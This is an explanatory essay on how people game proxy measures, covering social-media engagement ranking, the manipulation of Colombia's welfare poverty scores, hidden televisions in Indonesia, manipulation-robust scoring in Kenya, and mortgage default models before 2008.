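| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.355 | 0.315 |

The order flips at a reply weight of 17.5. The predictions are the same above and below that weight, so the company couldn't learn which order is better by making them more accurate. The hospital algorithm had the same limitation, since it predicted cost well but illness badly.

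X's newer code combines about sixty predictions, according to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A reply now has a weight of 5, copying the link has 20 and reporting the post has −234. These weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to actions that people have already taken, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score. For example, a one in 10,000 chance that a user will report a post lowers its score by 0.023, about as much as a 5 per cent chance of a like would raise it.

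The newer formula also adds 0.004 for every second the user is likely to spend looking at the post. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of such a signal, because people can't help staring at some posts they would never choose to share.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would help people interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal documents, which they described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

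Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

Emoji reactions began to count five times as much as likes in 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) in the Washington Post. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that the reasoning was that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response than a like. An angry face therefore counted as much as a heart in ranking a post.

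The points measured how much people interacted, whether or not they enjoyed it. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of one of BuzzFeed's own posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If 5,000 of those comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 150,000 likes before any multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He was not a neutral critic, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year.

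Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. If the attacks were truthful, this was honest gaming, because Facebook's rules allowed it. However, the parties were describing their own conduct and had an incentive to blame the algorithm.

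Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019 they also confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to an excerpt from the Post article in Machine Learning Times. These correlations don't show how much less of this material people would have seen with different weights.

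The change had mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

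Staff then tried to correct the formula. One part of it, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the model predicted it would attract comments and shares as it passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When a team leader, Anna Stepanov, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it significantly reduced MSI, according to her memo. The company was now judging corrections to the proxy partly by their effect on that same proxy. Some corrections may have had little effect on engagement, though. According to a short note on the Post article, *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and saw no effect on engagement.

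Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is true, but the internal researchers had made the narrower claim that the new weights rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. He also said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. According to Canal Meio, another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said Facebook had tested several versions of MSI before launch.

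### From clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube has changed its proxy several times. It says in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that it first ranked videos by popularity and later used clicks to personalise its suggestions. By 2011, it had noticed that a click doesn't show that the viewer wanted the video. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several promising titles and find only fans talking about the match, but the system would count each click as a success.

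In 2012, YouTube began using watch time to recommend videos, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The change was a failure when measured by views, the old proxy, but the company kept it because it believed viewers were getting more value. Watch time was also a flawed proxy, because people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it the next day.

YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Most people don't fill in the surveys, so a model predicts what they would have answered, and YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions. This check covers only people who respond to surveys, and those who ignore them may feel differently. According to Arab News, Cristos Goodrow and Jim McFadden, who worked on the system,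 said the aim was to avoid the bad feelings that follow hours of uninspiring videos.

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would lead YouTube to recommend some false videos, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. The company trains another model on human evaluators' judgements and uses it to demote what it calls borderline content, however much viewers like it. After this demotion began in 2019, US watch time for recommended borderline videos from channels people didn't subscribe to fell by 70 per cent.

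Demoting tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. If that figure is right, the ranking had been promoting videos that reduced viewing in the longer run, so it was falling short even on its own proxy.

These are all the company's own figures. Search Engine Journal notes that clicks and watch time remain part of the system, and the Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being despite its talk of satisfaction. YouTube says its system doesn't follow a set formula, so outsiders can't check how much a good survey answer counts compared with an extra ten minutes of viewing.

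### Whether Twitter users wanted what they got

Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people do, from *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. An engagement ranker relies on revealed preferences. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the two agree.

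In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users and had them install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each person and hid the page so that participants wouldn't see them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about hostility and their view of each side.

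| Algorithm's choices compared with the newest tweets | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

*Differences in standard deviations*

The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers with a worse opinion of that side, by 0.17. The same people saw both sets of tweets, so differences in whom they follow can't explain these results. An earlier study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

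The last row of the table only partly supports the idea that engagement is a poor proxy for satisfaction. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political choices less than the newest political tweets, so it presumably did better on other subjects. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so their behavior conflicts with their stated preferences on politics.

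Economists usually trust behaviour more than surveys, and that makes some sense here. Someone who enjoys political arguments may not like to admit it, and would then underrate the tweets the algorithm picked. But people also pay attention to things they don't want more of, as when drivers slow down to look at a car crash.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on the survey answers. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's, with fewer partisan tweets and less political hostility.

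However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Part of what made the feed more pleasant, as people had asked, was that it contained fewer tweets from political opponents. It did not detectably improve readers' opinions of either side compared with Twitter's feed.

This side effect may be avoidable. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing the number of tweets from the reader's own side. A platform would also have far more than twenty posts to choose from, including civil ones by opponents, whereas Twitter's engagement formula had selected about half of the posts in this test. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users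 in general, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment.

### Whether feeds change political attitudes

Evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for satisfaction doesn't settle whether ranking by engagement affects politics, because a person can resent an angry post without changing their mind, or enjoy a feed that slowly changes their opinions.

In the largest early experiments, researchers working with Meta changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election, but none of the changes detectably affected polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the changes: showing posts in chronological order, limiting reshares, showing less from like-minded sources and removing political adverts. The chronological feed did lower engagement.

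Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suggest that switching off a feed algorithm may not undo its political effects. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who already had the algorithmic feed showed no political change when switched to the chronological one. Switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For instance, 25.2 per cent of these users called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed.

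The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations. Some users followed conservative activists as a result, and people kept following such accounts after they left the algorithmic feed. This would explain why switching it off changed so little. However, only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen that setting themselves, so they may react differently from other users.

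Neither switch affected party loyalty or *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shift to the right can't be attributed to engagement weights, because the experiment compared X's whole algorithm with no algorithm. The owner's other choices may have contributed.

Two other experiments changed the ranking itself and did affect hostility between parties. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes both. The researchers used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. On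 a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but a survey the day after the experiment ended found no significant effect on emotions.

Reposts, likes and time on the site did not change significantly. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, but political posts in general got more than posts on other subjects. An engagement ranker may therefore spread hostility mainly by showing people more politics. In an experiment away from live platforms, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised.

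Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 participants from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned people either to a control group that kept its normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, X and Reddit. Some rankings promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties.

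The researchers compare this effect with the long-term rise in US polarisation of about 0.6 degrees a year, which makes it sound larger than it is. It was also one of ten planned outcomes, and ten independent tests would have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one result this strong by luck. But all five rankings had effects in the same direction, and the size is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The new feeds had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news.

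This experiment also shows that reducing polarisation doesn't always make users happier. Participants with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, and worsened people's experience the most, by 0.068. Engagement didn't consistently follow either measure. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

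These field experiments all changed what a few thousand people saw, but not what everybody else wrote. If the Polish party turned negative because of Facebook's weights, its posts would have appeared in both treatment and control feeds, so comparing the two groups would have missed that effect. Even a company that kept some users on an old ranking for years would miss it, because authors would write for the majority on the new one. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarisation if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because authors would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible given what the parties told Facebook, but Stray and colleagues' experiment could not test it.

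## Poverty scores that decide who gets welfare

Research on poverty scores comes closer than the feed experiments to showing how people respond to a scoring rule. Colombia's government gave local officials its formula partway through a ten-year survey, and researchers in Indonesia and Kenya randomly varied what people knew or expected about a score.

### Estimating income from roofs and televisions

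A government that wants to help poor households can often check their income in tax records. In many developing countries, those records don't exist because most people work informally and pay no tax. Interviewers instead go door to door and note things that are easier to establish, such as the roof material, the number of children or whether the family has a fridge. A formula based on earlier survey data estimates each household's income from the answers, and households below a cutoff get the aid. Pakistan, Nigeria, Mexico, Indonesia and the Philippines all use this method, called a *proxy means test*, according to *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020).

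Welfare programs try to reach households in need, using a poverty score as a proxy for need. A low score qualifies a household for benefits, so gaming the score means lowering it.

Each question on a poverty survey works like a small tax on whatever it asks about. England and Scotland once taxed windows as a sign of wealth, and some owners boarded them up. A family that might lose its benefits for owning a television can go without one. This is honest gaming, because the family answers truthfully but is no poorer than before. The family can also hide the television under a cloth when the interviewer comes, which is adversarial gaming.

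### The step at 47

Colombia began its Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN, in 1994. It scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on their answers about utilities, housing, education, family make-up and income. In towns, families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and later for other programmes. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and entered its own data.

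*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, excluding the wealthier neighbourhoods. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the poverty score formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people had scores just below the eligibility cutoff than just above it.

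| Year | Estimated drop in the distribution at 47 |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.03 |
| 1995 | 0.08 |
| 1996 | 0.08 |
| 1997 | 0.02 |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

The drops up to 1997 are small enough to be chance, while those from 1998 on are not.

This comparison is called a *density test*, and the economist Justin McCrary published a formal version in 2008. Families with a score of 47 live much like families with a score of 48, so if nobody interferes, there should be about as many of each. The test fits one smooth curve to the number of people at each score below the cutoff and another to the numbers above it. If the curves don't meet at the cutoff, somebody has probably moved people across it.

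The test needs a lot of data. If 10,000 families score 47 and 7,000 score 48, the difference is too large to be chance, because counts of that size typically vary by only about 100. With only 10 families at 47 and 7 at 48, the difference could easily be chance.

A step in the distribution doesn't show who moved the scores or which families benefited, and the test misses manipulation that moves people well past the cutoff. Researchers use the test mainly to check their own methods, because they often measure a programme's effects by comparing people just below a cutoff with people just above it. That comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Lenders' credit score cutoffs raise the same problem.

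Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the step. The formula itself did not produce it, since the scores from its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers were smoothly distributed. Colombia's 1999 recession is also unlikely to explain it, because no step appeared when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not decide anyone's benefits. They also found no sign that interviewers had moved on to poorer places over time, which would have shifted the whole distribution toward lower scores without creating a sudden drop at exactly 47.

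### Who changed the answers

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the scores on file. Whoever lowered the scores had therefore usually changed the answers instead of typing in a new total. A few municipalities, however, recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce.

They then looked for families in the same municipality and month whose four component scores were identical, and flagged the places where this was unusually common. About 415,000 people fell into this group. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 household survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. They all gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and their forms listed the same supervisor,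 coordinator and data entry clerk. Tens of thousands of families could hardly have arranged this themselves. The density test would also miss this case, because 31 is so far below the cutoff.

Local politicians had an electoral motive. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office later. In the early years, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits. Interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, especially before the one in October 1997. After 1998 these peaks disappeared and the step at 47 appeared. Camacho and Conover suggest that mayors switched from offering interviews to offering low scores once the formula made scores easy to fake and voters understood that the score mattered. In the 2011 journal version, they call offering interviews strategic and offering low scores corrupt.

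The evidence linking manipulation to elections is weaker than the evidence that manipulation occurred. In the six months before an election, the excess of scores just below the cutoff was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer. A one standard deviation increase in competitiveness went with an increase of about 0.18 standard deviations in the excess, based on only 132 observations. Camacho and Conover found no clear link in the same months a year earlier, which fits their explanation, but the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be chance. They also found slightly less manipulation where there were more community organisations or newspaper readers.

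By their rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified according to the household surveys. They put the cost at around 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have needed help that the formula denied them, in which case the false answers corrected an error in the proxy. But there is no reason to expect a mayor seeking votes to choose the neediest families.

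### Asking 25 million households about televisions

Indonesia keeps its formula secret. In 2015, its government interviewed 25 million households, about 40 per cent of the population, and let Banerjee and colleagues add two questions that varied at random between the country's 34 provinces. One was either whether the household owned a flat-screen television or how many rooms it had. The other was about either mobile phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. The formula ignored the answers to all four questions, but the public didn't know this. Most questions had stayed the same from one census to the next, so a household could reasonably expect the new ones to come up again and affect its benefits.

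About six months later, government interviewers asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items in a separate survey unrelated to benefits. The share of households that reported owning a flat-screen television was 1.7 percentage points lower where the earlier census had included the television question. This is a fall of about 15 per cent, since 11 per cent of all households reported owning one. The difference had disappeared a year later. The other three questions had no detectable effect on answers in either year.

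To find out whether people had really gone without televisions, the researchers obtained sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90 per cent of the market. Sales would have had to fall by 61 per cent to reduce ownership by 15 per cent within six months. They did not fall at all, so nearly all of the reported decline must have come from people who owned a television and didn't admit it.

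Banerjee and colleagues calculate that sales could not have fallen by more than about 4 per cent. I trust this figure less than the general conclusion, because the firm released totals for only four groups of provinces. In two of the three statistical models, asking about SIM cards seemed to raise television sales by about a fifth. I see no clear reason why it would, so the groups probably differed in other ways. Even so, a fall of 61 per cent would have been obvious.

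Phone companies' records showed no clear change in the number of SIM cards, but they were too imprecise to rule out even a fall of a quarter. The survey answers rule out a fall of more than about 3 per cent in the number of SIM cards people reported, and anyone who had given one up to look poorer would have had no reason to hide it.

People lied only about televisions, perhaps because that lie helped them most. The researchers estimate that denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by about 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easier to hide than the number of rooms, which an interviewer can count by walking through the house.

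The experiment could not measure lying in the benefits census, because the provinces without the television question had no answers to compare. If people hid their televisions in a later survey that couldn't affect their benefits, they may well have hidden them in the census, which could. The false answers also did some damage to the later survey, which Indonesia uses to calculate its poverty rates.

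### What it costs to fake a phone call

Neither study measured how hard each answer was to fake, which an operator needs to know to allow for faking. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment that measured this directly in Kenya, where 27 per cent of adults had a loan from a phone-based lender at the time. These lenders' apps record how applicants use their phones and calculate a credit score from it. Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built a similar app that paid people small sums each week, and 1,557 people in Nairobi agreed to install it.

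In some weeks the app paid people for one particular behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 cents) for each text they sent, at rates the researchers set at random. The more people changed their behaviour for a given rate, the easier it must have been to change. Suppose that someone earns *b* cents for each extra action, and that *d* extra actions cost them ½ × *c* × *d*² in money and trouble. Their gain is

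*b* × *d* − ½ × *c* × *d*²

which is largest when *d* = *b*/*c*. The researchers observed *b* and *d*, so they could work out *c*. According to their 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the retitled version of the study, *c* was about 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. At one cent per action, the formula predicts about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls made and one received.

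People also differed in how easily they could fake, with those at the 90th percentile able to do it 2.5 times as easily as those at the 10th. The operator therefore can't correct for faking by subtracting the same amount from every score.

### A rule that allows for faking

The standard model chose the weights that best predicted a trait, such as income, from people's normal phone use. The researchers' *strategy-robust* rule chose the weights that would predict the trait best after people had changed their behaviour in response. It assumed that each behaviour would shift by its weight divided by a measure of how hard it is to change. A behaviour that is easy to fake therefore gets less weight, even if it predicts income well when nobody is faking it.

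| Effect on the payment for a "high-income earner" | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 cents | +0.54 cents |
| Each text sent | −0.40 cents | −0.11 cents |
| Each text received | +0.07 cents | 0 |
| Each evening text | 0 | −0.12 cents |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters, because people can easily stop texting for a week.

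The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a high income or another trait, such as high intelligence. They randomly assigned each person one of the two rules and either kept it secret or showed the exact formula, with sliders for calculating the payment. People who didn't know the rule tended to guess wrong, making fewer calls and sending more texts, though these changes were too small to be sure of.

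| Typical error in the payment | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, rule secret | $3.24 | $3.23 |
| Income, rule published | $3.87 | $3.66 |
| All three traits, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| All three traits, rule published | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent across the three traits. When published, the robust rule had an error only 8 per cent above that of the standard rule kept secret. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) puts the latter figure at 9.3 per cent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 18 per cent. An operator that has to publish its formula would therefore lose some accuracy with the robust rule, but probably much less than with the standard one.

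The results for income alone are less convincing. When people could see the formula, they made an average of 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts a week, but neither change was clearly different from zero. At the standard rule's rates, these changes are worth about 14 cents, yet the typical error rose by 63 cents. Either a few people changed their behaviour far more than the average, or part of the rise is chance, since each income figure for actual payments comes from fewer than 100 weekly results.

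Phone use was also a poor proxy for income to begin with. A model with twelve phone behaviours explained about 2 per cent of the differences in income and about the same for intelligence. Of the three traits, it predicted only overall phone activity well, and that is itself a summary of phone use. A lender whose score predicts repayment well would have more to lose from faking.

Companies more often respond to faking by keeping the rule secret and retraining the model on new data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with an example chosen to show how standard methods can fail. The model's average squared error was 0.27 before anyone faked and almost 4,000 afterwards. Retraining did nearly as well as the robust rule only after the operator had announced about a thousand successive rules and seen how people responded to each. The robust rule had an error of 1.9 from the start. Its error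 rose to 10.8 when the researchers doubled the estimates of how hard each behaviour was to fake and ignored links between behaviours, but that was still far below the standard model's error after faking.

Few operators can spend months paying people to fake behaviour, so the researchers also tried a survey asking how much people would change their behaviour for a given reward. For income, their model predicted that a published rule based on the survey would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 for one based on the payment experiment and $3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, the survey-based rule did no better than the standard one, though even the experiment-based rule gained little.

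### Why Colombia's scores failed

The results from Colombia and Indonesia differ partly because the studies measured different things. Camacho and Conover studied the scores themselves, while Banerjee and colleagues studied television ownership and later survey answers. Gaming was negligible in Indonesia in the sense that people kept buying televisions, but about one owner in seven seems to have lied about having one. Nobody has shown that Indonesia's scores would pass a density test.

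Knowledge of the formula still seems to have mattered a lot. Colombian mayors already wanted votes and controlled the data before 1998, but the step appeared only after they received the pamphlet. The Kenyan experiment supports this explanation because its researchers randomly chose who saw the rule. An Indonesian family could guess that owning a television counted against it, but not by how much or whether its score was near the cutoff, so it would have had to sell the television without knowing whether that would help it qualify.

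The cases also differ in who did the gaming. A household can lie only about itself, and an interviewer may notice, whereas a Colombian official with access to the data could change thousands of records with little more effort than changing one, and could expect votes in return. An experiment like the Kenyan one would not measure the official's risk of getting caught, which is the relevant deterrent to this kind of gaming.

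Colombia's government responded with a second census in 2003, which had new questions, a secret formula and limits on interviews before elections in certain municipalities. Secrecy makes it harder for officials to aim for the cutoff, but families can still hide possessions such as a fridge. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that found that individuals manipulated the new census too.

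## Credit scores and mortgage default models

In the US mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis, a borrower's credit score could become misleading even when every number in the file was correct, because lenders stopped gathering information that the score didn't cover. Colombia's poverty scores failed for a different reason: officials changed the answers used to calculate them.

The target is a borrower who repays, and the proxy is the probability of default that a statistical model calculates from a few facts about the borrower and the loan. The operators are the investors who buy mortgages and the agencies that rate those mortgages. They never meet the borrower and depend on the lender, who does.

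### From a loan file to a default probability

The best-known input to mortgage default models is the FICO score, which summarises a person's credit history but ignores income and assets. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means less risk. Another input is the loan-to-value ratio, the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value.

To fit a default model, an analyst takes old loans with known outcomes and gives each one a risk index:

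*z* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × FICO score + *β*₂ × loan-to-value ratio + *β*₃ × interest rate + …

The index converts into a probability:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

An index of −2.75 gives a probability of 6 per cent, and an index of −1.75 gives 15 per cent. A computer searches for the weights (the *β*s) that make the defaults and repayments in the old data most likely. The analyst then applies the same weights to new loans.

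A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to find out things that aren't in any database, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or whether the appraiser exaggerated the value of the house. Economists call this *soft information* because an outsider can't verify it. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios are *hard information*.

In *securitisation*, lenders sell their loans to buyers who bundle them and sell investors a claim on the payments. Investors can base the price only on hard information. Subprime loans mostly go to people with recent credit problems, and the share of these loans that was securitised rose from about 30 per cent in 1997 to almost 85 per cent in 2006.

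Suppose that 100 applicants have identical files and 12 of them would default. A lender that plans to keep its loans interviews everyone and turns down six of the 12. Six of the 94 loans it makes fail, so a model fitted to them predicts a default rate of 6.4 per cent. A few years later, the lender starts selling all its loans and stops interviewing applicants. It lends to all 100 applicants in an identical pool, and 12 per cent default. The model still predicts 6.4 per cent because the information in the files is the same.

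### A model fitted before the boom

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, looked for this effect in data on securitised subprime loans. They fitted a default model to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold about 35 per cent of subprime loans. They then used it to predict which loans from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70 per cent, would default within two years.

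The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew as securitisation spread. For loans made in 2004, it predicted a default rate of about 6 per cent, but the actual rate was 13.9 per cent. It did worst on borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003 on, it also did worse on *low-documentation* loans, for which borrowers provided no proof of income. Lenders would have learned the most from interviewing these borrowers.

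As a check, Rajan and colleagues fitted models to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s and used them to predict defaults on loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. The average error was close to zero.

Falling house prices cannot fully explain the model's failure, because it was already failing on loans from 2001 to 2004, and the national index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. For later loans, the researchers refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then added the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the following two years, information no forecaster could have had in advance.

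| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

*Actual default rate minus predicted rate, in percentage points*

Rajan and colleagues report that about half of the error remains after adjusting for house prices (59 per cent for 2005 and 40 per cent for 2006). Even these shares may be too high, because the refitted models were based mostly on data from years of rising prices and had to extrapolate to falling ones. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and it could account for some of the error that the researchers attribute to lenders.

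Nobody recorded soft information, so the evidence about it is indirect, and the best of it comes from interest rates. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in borrowers' rates, so lenders were presumably considering other things too. By 2006, the two numbers explained almost 50 per cent. Rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores. If lenders had only become more willing to lend to riskier borrowers and charge them accordingly, rates should have spread out.

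The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), describes lenders' incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics investors saw, even when other facts pointed to a weaker borrower.

Using a longer history of loans doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because lenders behaved differently when they made the older loans. In November 2007, after the market had fallen, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without any documentation by about 60 per cent.

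### Either side of 620

A difference between two periods can have other causes. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) instead compared loans made at the same time to people with almost identical credit scores. They argued that investors followed a rule of thumb and bought loans more readily if the borrower scored at least 620. A lender would therefore check an applicant who scored 619 more carefully than one who scored 621, because it might have to keep the first applicant's loan but would expect to sell the second's.

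The data covered more than a million securitised home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, more than twice as many went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below it. Scores in the general population show no such jump at 620, so the jump in loans reflects what lenders and investors did. This differs from the Colombian case, where a similar jump showed that somebody had moved scores across the cutoff.

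Loans just above 620 defaulted about 20 per cent more often than those just below, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. The difference was one percentage point on an average of 5 per cent. Fully documented loans had a similar jump in number at 600 but no significant difference in defaults. That fits the theory, because a lender with proof of income has less to gain from asking further questions. The journal version, by Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), likewise limits the finding to loans for which soft information matters.

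Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, traced the number 620 instead to guidance from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most US mortgages. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders that a basic review was enough for applicants scoring above 660. Lenders were to examine the whole credit history of applicants between 620 and 660, and to be particularly thorough with those below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance, and both companies built the cutoffs into software that most lenders used. Lenders therefore had a reason to check less above 620 whether or not they expected to sell the loan.

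Such a rule can make sense for a lender that keeps every loan. Suppose defaulters repay nothing, and a detailed check costs $2 for every $100 lent and identifies 40 per cent of the applicants who would default. The check pays for itself only if more than 5 per cent of applicants would default. If the default rate without checks is exactly 5 per cent at a score of 620 and falls as scores rise, the lender should check only applicants below 620. Just below that score, about five in every 100 applicants would default. The check catches two of them, leaving three defaults among 98 loans, or 3.1 per cent. Just above 620, the lender doesn't check, and about 5 per cent default. The default rate therefore jumps at the cutoff even though the lender hasn't sold any loans.

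The two explanations predict different patterns of loan sales. If easier selling caused the careless checking, the share of loans sold should rise at 620. Keys and colleagues couldn't test this with their main dataset, which contained only loans lenders had sold. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept.

| Loans made in 2003–2007 | Cutoff | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
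|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 620 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
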